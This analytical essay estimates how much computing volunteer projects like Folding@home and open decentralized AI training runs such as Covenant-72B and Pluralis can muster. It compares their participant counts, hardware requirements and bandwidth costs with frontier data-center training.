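If every PC owner heard about volunteer computing and the other shares stayed the same, between 0.6% and 1.2% of PCs, or 12 to 24 million, would be enrolled at a time. The average device in Anderson's 2018 total delivered about 133 gigaFLOPS after accounting for the time it was off and any duplicated work. At that speed, those PCs would supply 1.6 to 3.2 exaFLOPS.

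The total would be only 0.3 to 0.6 exaFLOPS at the 26 gigaFLOPS per computer that Lavoie and Hendren's BOINC figures imply. New recruits would probably have slower machines than existing volunteers, which favors the lower end. Even the highest of these totals is less than 2% of the low end of Anderson's range.

Keeping that many machines enrolled would also be difficult. If machines stayed an average of 213 days, projects would need 56,000 to 113,000 new ones a day, compared with SETI@home's 1,600. At that pace, projects would run out of people willing to join in about five years, unless former volunteers came back or people who had declined changed their minds.

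The actual share is shrinking. BOINC's 130,853 active computers in August 2026 would be less than 0.01% of 2 billion PCs. In his history, Anderson puts the number lower, at about 60,000 and falling.

### Folding@home's share of suitable GPUs

Volunteer computing reached its highest speed during Folding@home's surge, and GPUs supplied most of that speed, so a reasonable measure of mobilization is the share of the world's suitable GPUs that took part. The project had about 280,000 of them at its peak by the three-day count. If each of the world's 2 billion PCs had contained one suitable GPU, the share would have been 0.014%.

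The real share was higher, because many PCs had only a basic graphics chip that was too slow or unsupported. It is uncertain how many PCs had a suitable GPU in 2020. In 2011, 41% of BOINC users' computers had a usable GPU made by Nvidia or ATI (now AMD). The share among all PCs was probably lower, because volunteers tend to own better hardware than other people, but capable GPUs became more common over the next nine years.

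| Assumed share of PCs with a suitable GPU | Suitable GPUs | Folding@home's peak share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 million | 0.28% |
| 10% | 200 million | 0.14% |
| 20% | 400 million | 0.07% |
| 40% | 800 million | 0.035% |

These shares are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on which one is right. Folding@home would have reached at least 1% of suitable GPUs only if the world had no more than 28 million of them, or about one for every 70 PCs.

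The 50-day estimate of about 635,000 GPUs would more than double every share in the table, but it includes many machines that had already stopped.

### Why the share of machines and the share of power differ

In 2018, the share of PCs taking part was about 23 times the share of power delivered, mostly because the second share compares the volunteers' delivered speed with the theoretical speed of all PCs. The average participating device delivered about 4% of the 3 teraFLOPS that Anderson assumed for each PC. Devices were off or busy some of the time, were often not new, and rarely ran their GPUs near theoretical speed.

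The gap was much smaller before GPUs became important. SETI@home's 331,785 active computers in 2006 were about 0.033% of the world's PCs. If the average PC was as fast as those in SETI@home, at 1.6 gigaFLOPS, the world total was about 1.6 exaFLOPS, and SETI@home's 95.5 teraFLOPS was 0.006% of it. SETI@home's share of machines was therefore only five to six times its share of computing power.

Computers also varied less in speed then. On average, a machine running Windows Server 2003 was only about four times as fast as one running Windows 98. GPUs later made the range far wider, and a volunteer with several GPUs could match many ordinary PCs. The share of SETI@home's active computers that reported having a GPU rose from 12.7% in September 2009 to 23.8% a year later, according to Heien and colleagues.

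Volunteers' better hardware, by contrast, raises their share of computing power relative to their share of machines. Curtis, a researcher at the University of Glasgow, found that enthusiasts who invest heavily in their computers process most of Folding@home's simulations. Some volunteers also own many machines. In 2006, about 1% of SETI@home's volunteers had more than 10 computers each, and together they owned 14% of the project's computers.

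Heien and colleagues found that SETI@home machines with faster processors and more memory tended to leave sooner, which reduces this advantage. They say the reasons are unclear. Timing may be part of the explanation, since faster machines were usually newer and had had less time to build up a long stay.

At its peak, Folding@home's share of the world's PCs was only three to four times its share of computing power, probably because so many of its volunteers had powerful GPUs.

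Multiplying the share of PCs that took part in 2018 by the theoretical power of all PCs would give 2.1 exaFLOPS, but projects received 0.093. A forecast based on the number of machines therefore needs a realistic estimate of the speed each one delivers.

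## How many participants have AI training projects drawn?

In September 2025, 303 people helped the startup Pluralis Research train a language model, the most for any run described here. A Bengali language model drew 40 volunteers in 2021, and Covenant-72B, which used far more computing power than either, drew at least 70 participants. The computing power of such runs has grown mainly because each participant contributes more, often a server with eight data-center GPUs. Most of the projects invited their contributors or limited how many could take part, so their headcounts are weak evidence of how many people would join if asked.

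### Unpaid volunteers

Some AI work splits into independent pieces, as ordinary volunteer computing does. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program begun in 2018, plays games against itself on volunteers' computers, and a central server trains the program on the results. MLC@Home, a BOINC project, used volunteers' machines to train many small, separate models. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) lists MLC@Home as one of only a few successful attempts to apply volunteer computing to machine learning.

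Training one model on many machines is harder, because the machines have to keep combining their results. Diskin and colleagues tried it with a language model for Bengali, which has over 230 million native speakers but few models of its own. They recruited 40 people, 30 of them Bengali speakers, who chose what hardware to contribute and for how long. The participants contributed 91 devices, but these weren't all home computers, because people could also use free cloud services.

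Most of the devices ran only now and then. Between 15 and 35 were usually active at once, depending on the time of day where the volunteers lived. The median volunteer gave about a day and a half of GPU time over the eight-day run. A few gave more than 200 hours, which took more than one device because the run lasted about 192 hours. Activity dropped in the last three days, probably because volunteers could see on a public dashboard that the model had stopped improving.

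The organizers added 16 cloud GPUs of their own. If the count of 15 to 35 excludes these GPUs, they made up a third to a half of the machines running at a typical moment. Together the machines trained the model 1.8 times as fast as eight V100s, a data-center GPU from 2017, so the collaboration was about as fast as 14 V100s. The model, sahajBERT, beat two others built for Bengali or Indian languages on both tests the researchers ran.

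Forty people were recruited for the run, which wasn't a test of how many would join. Diskin and colleagues say the best way to recruit volunteers is an open question. They also mention experiments with several hundred active volunteers, in which most training steps had at least one participant with network trouble.

### Invited contributors

In 2024, the US startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the run needed about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

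At its peak, INTELLECT-1 ran on 14 nodes with eight H100 data-center GPUs each, or 112 in total. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) lists 26 contributors who donated computing power. They include the AI companies Hugging Face and Arcee AI and the research firm SemiAnalysis, but most of the names are online handles. Some may have been private individuals, but hardly anyone keeps eight H100s at home, so they more likely rented the servers or had access to them through work.

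*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes INTELLECT-1 as limited to approved participants, along with Consilience 40B, a model that Nous Research began training in 2025 on its Psyche network. Nous's account of the network doesn't give a headcount for Consilience. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes Psyche's machines as "spread out through data centers". Psyche therefore lets several data centers train one model together, and its participants have little in common with SETI@home's.

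Participation figures for Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, differ widely. The newsletter Import AI (2025) counted 18 distinct contributors in April 2025, spread across America, Australia and northern Europe. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports more than 800 nodes. Both could be right, since the first figure is for contributors partway through the run and the second is for machines.

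INTELLECT-2 could use so many machines because it started from an already trained 32-billion-parameter model and improved it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the contributed machines only had to generate attempts, which they could do independently. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, centrally.

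### Contributors paid in tokens

Covenant-72B is the largest of these models, with 72 billion parameters, and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Covenant AI was training it on its Templar network by December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant, or peer, was expected to have at least eight B200s, a newer and faster data-center GPU than the H100. A server with eight B200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

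Templar runs on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants earn cryptocurrency for useful computing. Payment gives participants a reason to cheat, since random numbers take much less computing to produce than real training results. Templar therefore checks whether each submission in a sample improves the model. It also compares the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. A participant who copied someone else's work would tend to show no greater improvement on the assigned data, and would lose points.

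At least 70 peers contributed over the run, but on average only 24.4 were submitting results at any one time. The system used the work of an average of 16.9 of them, out of a maximum of 20, so about 30% of submissions had no effect on the model. Some were faulty or suspicious, and others were surplus because the project kept more peers active than it needed so that it could quickly replace any that left.

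Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound because they counted registration slots on the blockchain, and a slot can pass from one owner to another. But there could be fewer than 70 separate operators if some held several slots.

Even with payment, fewer peers contributed than the developers expected, so they had to extend the training schedule partway through.

The published settings also suggest a training speed of about 0.08 exaFLOPS, based on 20 peers processing about 236 million tokens in a round of roughly 21 minutes. Epoch AI gives Templar's effective speed as 0.9 exaFLOPS, 11 times as much. That is close to what 24 peers' B200s could theoretically do with 8-bit numbers, so it may be the network's capacity rather than the speed it achieved.

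### Open runs for smaller GPUs

Pluralis came closest to inviting the general public to join. It splits a model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and each machine holds only one, so people can take part with a single gaming GPU.

Pluralis' first public run, Node0-7.5B, lasted just over three weeks in September 2025. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, reports 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Many participants had internet connections slower than 100 megabits per second, which suggests they were at home. Others may have rented consumer GPUs instead. Spheron, a GPU rental company, published a guide, *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, on how to join the run from one of its machines.

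Most participants contributed very little. Snewin says that 78 of them supplied more than an exaFLOP each (10^18 operations in total). An RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card from 2020, could do that in about eight hours at its theoretical speed, or in less than two days at a fifth of that speed. The other 225 each supplied less than an exaFLOP, so together they supplied at most 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so at least 86% of the work came from the top 78 and any machines that Pluralis ran itself.

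The 1,700 GPUs can't all have been running throughout, because about 125 RTX 3090s at a fifth of their theoretical speed could have done all the training in three weeks. As with Folding@home's 50-day count, the total probably includes many machines that joined for only part of the training, and it may count some of them more than once.

Pluralis ran a larger project, Pluralis-8B, from May 14 to June 23, 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes took part, but Pluralis limited the run to about 60 at a time. The run reached that limit within two days of admitting the first node. Nodes left 607 times during the five weeks the run was open, or about 18 times a day, so the average stay was only three or four days. About half of the admitted contributors came back at least once.

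Many of these nodes were probably not home computers. The median node had 504 GB of memory, while a typical home PC has 16 or 32 GB. Pluralis allowed one data-center GPU model, the L40S, along with consumer and workstation cards. L40S machines made up 22% of all the nodes that took part but 29% to 35% of those connected at a given time, so they tended to stay longer than the others. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says its runs combine home GPUs with cloud machines and GPUs that small operators rent out.

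Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. On May 19, just before most contributors joined, Pluralis' dashboard put the company's share at 92%. The share later fell, and Avraham and colleagues give enough detail to estimate by how much:

- The run's GPUs had a combined theoretical speed of 39.7 petaFLOPS, of which the five middle stages had 27.7.
- Pluralis ran all 24 nodes in the first and last stages, at about 0.5 petaFLOPS each.
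- It also ran four nodes in each middle stage. If these were equally fast, they supplied about 10 petaFLOPS.
- This leaves 17.6 petaFLOPS for the outside contributors, or 44% of the total.

The contributors probably did closer to a third of the work, because GPUs in the middle stages reached only about 20% of their theoretical speed, compared with 36% to 39% in the stages that Pluralis ran alone.

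Whether these contributors count as unpaid depends on the definition. Pluralis wants contributors to own the finished models collectively and share in their value, so some may have joined hoping for a return, which SETI@home never offered.

The company held another run, Pluralis-13B, in September 2026. It was a short test of new software, with 62.4 billion tokens.

### The runs compared

The table lists the runs by date. A dash means the sources give no figure. Most of the FLOP totals assume six operations per parameter per token, but the Pluralis-8B total comes from its developers.

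| Run | Participants | Machines | Minimum hardware | Terms | Main type of hardware | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sahajBERT, 2021 | 40 | 91 devices, usually 15–35 at once | None set | Unpaid | Home computers and free cloud services | – |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | At least 26 | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | – | Invited, donated | Data center | 6 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 18 (in April) | Over 800 nodes | – | – | – | – |
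| Consilience 40B, 2025 | – | – | – | Invited | Data center | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 303 | Over 1,700 GPUs | GPU with 16 GB | Open | Consumer GPUs, at home or rented | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Covenant-72B, 2025–26 | At least 70 | 16.9 peers on average, or at least 135 B200s | Eight B200s | Open, paid in tokens | Data center | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 208 (by internet address) | 330 nodes, about 60 at once | GPU with 24 GB, 80 GB of main memory | Open up to the limit | Consumer and professional GPUs, many in servers | 3.1 × 10^22, about a third from contributors |
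| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | – | – | – | – | Mixed | 4.9 × 10^21 |

### More people or larger contributions?

The runs that used the most computing weren't the ones with the most people. Covenant-72B had less than a quarter as many participants as Node0 but used about 300 times as much computing. That is about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per person for Node0 and 7 × 10^21 per peer for Covenant-72B, or about 1,300 times as much.

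The data-center runs attracted more participants over time, from at least 26 for INTELLECT-1 to at least 70 for Covenant-72B. But the number of servers working at once barely changed, from a peak of 14 for INTELLECT-1 to an average of 16.9 for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. Its B200s are more than twice as fast as INTELLECT-1's H100s, and most of the remaining difference must come from running for longer and wasting less time on communication.

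Pluralis's first two public runs show a similar pattern. Outside contributors did roughly 10^22 FLOP of the work on Pluralis-8B, or about 5 × 10^19 for each of the 208 internet addresses admitted. That average is around nine times Node0's, though Pluralis-8B had fewer participants. The hardware also improved during the Pluralis-8B run. Between late May and late June, the RTX 4090's share of connected nodes fell from 32% to 9% as newer and larger cards replaced it.

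Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in decentralized training runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020. The headcounts in the table rose at most eightfold, from 40 in 2021 to 303 in 2025. Even if the largest run had drawn all 303 people, the average contribution per person would have had to grow about 80,000-fold to account for the increase.

### How hardware minimums shrink the pool

A BOINC volunteer's computer only has to hold one work unit. In AI training, a machine has to hold its part of the model, plus several other numbers that the training method tracks for each parameter. A common allowance is 16 bytes per parameter. Every Covenant-72B peer held a complete copy of the model, which takes about 1.15 terabytes at that rate. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Pluralis could accept much smaller machines because it split its model into stages, but it still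 had to set a minimum.

The Folding@home volunteer vica153, for example, has an RTX 4060, a recent gaming card with 8 GB of memory. The card can run Folding@home day and night, but it has only half the memory that Node0 required and a third of what Pluralis-8B required.

Pluralis-8B also required 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The speed requirement came from tests in which machines with 50 or 100 megabits per second failed much more often to finish exchanging data with the others. A slow machine can also delay the others, because the whole model trains only as fast as its slowest stage.

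Each requirement further reduces the number of GPUs that qualify. Suppose 10% of the 280,000 GPUs at Folding@home's peak had enough memory, 10% of those were in computers with 80 GB of main memory, and half of those had a fast enough connection. Only 1,400 would have qualified. These percentages are invented, but each is generous for home computers in 2020.

### What the low headcounts show

Only Pluralis-8B has published figures on how many people tried to join and couldn't. It received 3,334,054 requests from only 612 internet addresses, because the software kept sending requests until it was admitted. Pluralis turned away 99.98% of the requests but admitted 208 of the addresses at least once. It never admitted the other 404. Successful applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours, while those who gave up usually did so within minutes.

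So the limit on places cut participation by about two-thirds, but without it the run would still have drawn only hundreds of participants. That is few even compared with today's Folding@home, which had about 6,500 active users in August 2025. Demand may have been somewhat higher, since a full run probably discouraged some people from trying to join. The number of addresses is also only an approximate count of people, because one person can have several addresses and several people can share one.

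The 612 addresses measure interest among people who had heard of Pluralis and thought they had suitable hardware. Owners of ordinary gaming PCs couldn't take part, so the count doesn't show how many of them would lend their machines to train an AI model. None of these projects had a cause that as many people cared about as COVID-19, or anything like the press coverage Folding@home received in 2020.

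The headcounts of the invited runs are even weaker evidence of public interest. Prime Intellect needed a few well-connected servers for INTELLECT-1 and could not have used thousands of volunteers' laptops. Covenant-72B's count is some evidence of interest among paid operators, since the project offered rewards to anyone with the right server and still filled fewer than its 20 places on average.

More volunteers wouldn't necessarily have helped Pluralis either. Folding@home can give every new machine a separate simulation, as long as its servers can handle the load. In Pluralis-8B, the last stage limited training speed, and only Pluralis's own machines ran it, so extra contributors in the middle stages would have added little speed. Pluralis chose not to add machines to the last stage because more copies of it would have been more likely to drift apart and slow the model's learning.

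## How much AI training could a turnout like Folding@home's support?

If a volunteer AI training project drew as many GPUs as Folding@home did in 2020, today's home machines could do roughly 3 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is 6% to 8% of the largest known training run. Training over home internet connections would waste much of that compute, so the resulting model would probably be no better than one a data center could train with about 10^25 FLOP.

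### Correcting the speed

In December 2025, Epoch AI used Folding@home's peak to estimate how large a training run over the internet could get. It multiplied 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 100 days to get about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

That speed matches the x86-equivalent 50-day count on Folding@home's website in mid-April 2020. Using the three-day count of 1.01 exaFLOPS, also x86-equivalent, lowers the 100-day total to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At the native speed of about 0.53 exaFLOPS, the total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the original estimate.

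Gensyn, a company building a network for AI training, makes a similar comparison in its essay *GPT@home*. The essay puts the 20,000 A100 GPUs that trained GPT-4 at 6.28 exaFLOPS, a theoretical speed nearly three times Folding@home's headline speed. It gives the run's utilization as 32% to 36%, so the cluster delivered 2.0 to 2.3 exaFLOPS, about four times Folding@home's native peak.

Applying the same kind of discount to Folding@home's speed would probably count the same loss twice. Folding@home counted the operations in its simulation code rather than its GPUs' theoretical maximum, and it already assumed a low speed for each GPU. Cutting the speed by another 60% would give less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost certainly too low.

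### Allowing for the fall

The estimate also holds only if the peak lasts for 100 days. Folding@home probably lost half its volunteers within two to five months, so a training run that began at the peak would have slowed as they left.

Suppose that the speed starts at *P* and halves every *T* days. After *t* days it is *P* × 2^(−*t*/*T*), and if the run continues indefinitely, the total is:

total = *P* × *T* / ln 2

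A half-life of 63 days gives the same total as 91 days at full speed, because 63 divided by ln 2 (about 0.69) is about 91. The total for the first 100 days is the full total times 1 − 2^(−100/*T*), where *T* is the half-life in days. The table starts from the native peak of 0.53 exaFLOPS.

| Half-life | Total in the first 100 days | Total if the run never stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63 days (about 2 months) | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
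| 152 days (about 5 months) | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The decline therefore reduces the computing available to a 100-day run by 20% to 40%. A longer run would make up some of the loss, but slowly. Collecting 90% of all the computing the volunteers would ever provide takes 3.3 half-lives, or 7 to 17 months, and competitors would have released better models by then.

### Using the speed of AI training

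The corrections so far have all lowered the estimate, but one large correction raises it. Folding@home's speeds were measured on protein simulations in 2020, which mostly used 32-bit numbers. AI training uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and recent GPUs have tensor cores, circuits that multiply large grids of such numbers very quickly.

If 280,000 GPUs each sustained 50 teraFLOPS of this arithmetic, they would do about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, 26 times the total at the native speed. This estimate is for an equally large turnout today. The GPUs that ran Folding@home in 2020 couldn't have reached it, because many of them had no tensor cores.

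*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) measured how fast gaming cards can train language models, which helps show whether 50 teraFLOPS is realistic. An RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 GB of memory, trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 1,400 tokens per second with mostly 8-bit numbers. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 59 teraFLOPS. With 16-bit numbers, it trained at 900 tokens per second, or 38 teraFLOPS. The much more expensive RTX 4090 reached about 180 teraFLOPS with 8-bit numbers.

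These cards also came close to their theoretical speeds. The RTX 5060 Ti's utilization was 70% with 8-bit numbers and 79% with 16-bit ones. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s, gives about 73%, although the RTX 5090's tensor cores run at half speed when they add up results in 32-bit precision. But none of these GPUs had to exchange data over the internet. Schultheis and Alistarh ran their tests on a single card, and the RTX 5090s were in a cluster.

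Most gamers have slower cards than these. In the July 2026 hardware survey by Steam, an online store for PC games, the most common GPU was the RTX 3060, with about 3.7% of users, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. This card can't train with 8-bit numbers, and its theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers is about 25 teraFLOPS, or 20 at 80% utilization.

A reasonable guess for volunteers' cards is therefore about 30 teraFLOPS while training, since volunteers tend to have better hardware than other gamers. This guess is based on speeds measured on working cards, not the low averages that Folding@home assumed, so it has to be reduced to account for the time volunteers' computers are off. If the machines are available two-thirds of the time, each one averages 20 teraFLOPS, and 280,000 of them supply 5.6 exaFLOPS.

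That is about what 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-center GPUs deliver at 40% utilization. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s.

### What training needs that protein simulation doesn't

All these totals treat training as a set of independent work units, like Folding@home's, when it is actually a long series of steps. In each step, the machines process some text and calculate how to adjust every parameter, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. When each machine works on different text, the machines have to average their adjustments, or their copies of the model will diverge.

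Each set of adjustments is as large as the model itself, so it is slow to send over a home connection. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Exchanging one full set of 32-bit adjustments would take about 8 days. The model needed about 235,000 such updates, so training would take roughly 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish within 10 minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million parameters.

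Memory is the next obstacle. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) describes common gaming cards as having 6 to 12 GB, but full training can take 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Schultheis and Alistarh fit a model this size onto a 16 GB card by moving most of the data to the computer's main memory and recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. Their method still needs about 54 GB of main memory, more than most home PCs have.

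Splitting the model among machines solves part of this problem. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* points out that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 GB, but that covers just the parameters, at two bytes each. Training the layer at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 16 GB, which is too much for an 8 GB card unless it also uses main memory.

In the July 2026 Steam survey, 25.9% of users had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3% had 8 GB. HotHardware suspects the 16 GB figure is too high, because it probably includes basic graphics chips that share the computer's main memory. The most popular graphics card available with 16 GB was the RTX 5060 Ti, at 2.4% of users, and some of those cards are 8 GB versions.

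If only a quarter of the 280,000 GPUs had 16 GB of memory, and these averaged 40 teraFLOPS after accounting for time offline, the 70,000 qualifying GPUs would supply 2.8 exaFLOPS. Excluding the other three-quarters would only halve the computing power, because the remaining cards are faster.

Training is also easily disrupted when machines drop out. Meta had more than 400 unexpected interruptions while training Llama, or about eight a day, according to Gensyn. If home machines stayed an average of 213 days, as SETI@home's did, a network of 280,000 would permanently lose about 1,300 a day, and many more would shut down overnight. Folding@home only has to reassign a work unit when a volunteer leaves, but a training network needs spare copies of every part of the model and a way to continue without the missing machine.

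Finally, faulty hardware and cheating are harder to catch in AI training. Gensyn notes that different devices often get slightly different results for the same machine learning operation, so it is difficult to check work on a mixed network by comparing two machines' answers, as BOINC does.

### How much slow connections cost

Developers reduce communication by having each machine take many steps alone before synchronizing, and by compressing what it sends. DiLoCo, a method from Google, allows up to 500 steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of quality. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant took 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest adjustments from each block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each. This shrank the data by a factor of more than 146. Each participant also saved most of what it hadn't sent and added it to the next round. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds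 of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, so the GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 used 8-bit adjustments and synchronized every 100 steps, and its GPUs were busy 82.1% of the time.

The 70 seconds looks too short for the paper's connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Even after compression, one update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. The numbers would fit much better if the speeds were in mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast.

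On a home connection of 60 megabits per second, the upload alone would take more than four minutes. Covenant-72B's participants also downloaded one another's updates, so the data each one received grew with the number of participants. That worked with 20 participants, but with thousands, servers would have to average the updates first and send out a single result.

Infrequent synchronization also reduces how much the model learns from the same number of operations. According to research that Epoch AI cites, going from one machine to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a data center to produce an equally good model, and 280,000 would need about 12 times as much.

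Machines can avoid some of this penalty by sharing copies of the model. With 280 GPUs to each copy, there would be 1,000 copies to synchronize, and the penalty would be about fourfold. A Folding@home-sized turnout could then do as much training as about 10^25 FLOP in a data center. This estimate is very rough because it extends a trend measured on eight machines to a thousand.

Splitting a copy of the model across machines also slows training, because the machines must pass intermediate results to one another at every step. Pluralis reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained about half as fast over 200-megabit connections. Larger models should lose less speed, because as layers get wider, the computing grows with the square of the width, while the data passed between machines grows only in proportion to the width.

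### Comparison with frontier training runs

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to a July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's research summary. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models may have used much more. The table doesn't deduct losses from slow connections or lack of memory.

| Assumptions | Speed at the start | Total in 100 days | Share of Grok 4 |
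| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website's 50-day count, x86-equivalent | 2.43 exaFLOPS | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4% |
| Three-day count, x86-equivalent | 1.01 exaFLOPS | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2% |
| Three-day count, native | 0.53 exaFLOPS | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.9% |
| Same, with volunteers leaving | 0.53 exaFLOPS | 2.8 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.6% to 0.7% |
| Today's GPUs at a constant 50 teraFLOPS | 14 exaFLOPS | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 24% |
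| Today's GPUs averaging 20 teraFLOPS | 5.6 exaFLOPS | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10% |
| Same, with volunteers leaving | 5.6 exaFLOPS | 2.9 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 6% to 8% |

Epoch AI's original figure falls in the middle of the table because its large errors partly cancel out. Counting too many machines and using x86-equivalent speeds raise the figure, but greatly underestimating how fast each GPU can do training arithmetic lowers it.

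Even the most generous total is only a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. A data center could also do the work much faster. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete that many in a month. At that rate, it would take about a day and a half to do the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that would take Folding@home 100 days.

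### Is Folding@home a sign of untapped capacity?

Pluralis and Gensyn both cite Folding@home as a precedent, and both have a commercial interest in training models on many people's machines. Yet neither thinks volunteers alone would be enough. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls the surge a "temporary peak" and says that unpaid contributions can't match centralized training. Gensyn says volunteer projects are naturally limited in scale because the volunteers bear all the costs. The companies argue that if so many people took part for free, far more would do so if they were paid.

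Long, who works at Pluralis, compares Folding@home's peak with the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. He estimates the peak at 1.2 exaFLOPS and the H100s' theoretical speed at 350 exaFLOPS, almost 300 times as much. The comparison understates what home machines could do. At 40% utilization, Meta's GPUs would deliver about 140 exaFLOPS, only 25 times as much as 280,000 of today's home GPUs.

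He then turns to Bitcoin, whose participants earn money by running calculations that secure the network. In 2022 their electricity use averaged about 17 gigawatts, roughly 70 times what Meta's 350,000 H100s would draw. So people have already been paid to run far more hardware than any AI company had in one place.

But most Bitcoin mining machines can do only one kind of calculation, so they are useless for AI. Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a better precedent because its miners used GPUs. Gensyn says that at its peak Ethereum used about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, spread over several million GPUs. These figures are hard to reconcile, since that much electricity could power about 18 million RTX 4090s at full load. By either figure, Ethereum had at least ten times as many GPUs as Folding@home. If 3 million GPUs averaged 20 teraFLOPS, they would do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in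 100 days, as much as Grok 4's training.

I think Ethereum is good evidence that payment can attract millions of GPUs. It is much weaker evidence that those GPUs could train one model together, because mining, like protein folding, consists of independent calculations that need very little bandwidth.

Someone would also have to pay the participants, and home GPUs use electricity inefficiently. According to Schultheis and Alistarh, an H100 is about six times as fast as an RTX 4090 but uses only about one and a half times as much power. It therefore does nearly four times as much computing with the same electricity. The RTX 4090 is cheaper, at about $2,000 compared with $30,000 for an H100. A network of home GPUs could be cheap if people had already bought the cards for gaming, but running one at full power for 100 days would still cost a participant about $160 in electricity, at 15 cents per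 kilowatt-hour.

Long's solution is to pay participants with part ownership of the finished model. This works only if nobody can copy the complete model. Anyone who did could run it more cheaply in a data center, and the participants' shares would lose most of their value. So the model would have to stay split among many machines during and after training. Long says no system had yet combined all the technical features that even volunteer training would need at frontier scale. A network that pays its participants also needs a reliable way to check their work.

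The opposing view is that Folding@home's turnout is a poor guide to support for AI training, because it was a brief response to a pandemic. Training a company's language model has no comparable appeal, and open training runs have drawn only hundreds of participants. Folding@home's simulations could also run independently of one another.

That last point applies less to reinforcement learning like INTELLECT-2's, because machines can use a version of the model from a few steps earlier to generate attempts at problems. The machines generating these attempts used four times as much computing as the ones updating the model, according to Epoch AI. Still, each machine needs access to the whole model, and 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB even at 4 bits each.

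Epoch AI thinks networks for training over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It bases the lower figure on Folding@home and the higher one on Bitcoin. Combined with longer training, this would allow runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as the largest so far. Epoch AI says growth could continue at its current pace for three to six years, but at that pace, 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

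The lower figure appears to compare Folding@home's 2.43 exaFLOPS with a current training speed of about 0.08 exaFLOPS, which is also the speed implied by Covenant-72B's published settings. Training speed could grow only about sevenfold before reaching Folding@home's native peak, but an equal turnout with today's GPUs would allow about 70-fold growth.

The 3,000-fold figure comes from the roughly $30 billion that Bitcoin miners have invested in equipment and buildings, which would pay for about a gigawatt of AI data centers. A network would reach that scale only if people bought new hardware for AI training, as miners did for Bitcoin, rather than just lending idle computers. Epoch AI doesn't expect training over the internet to catch up with the frontier this decade.
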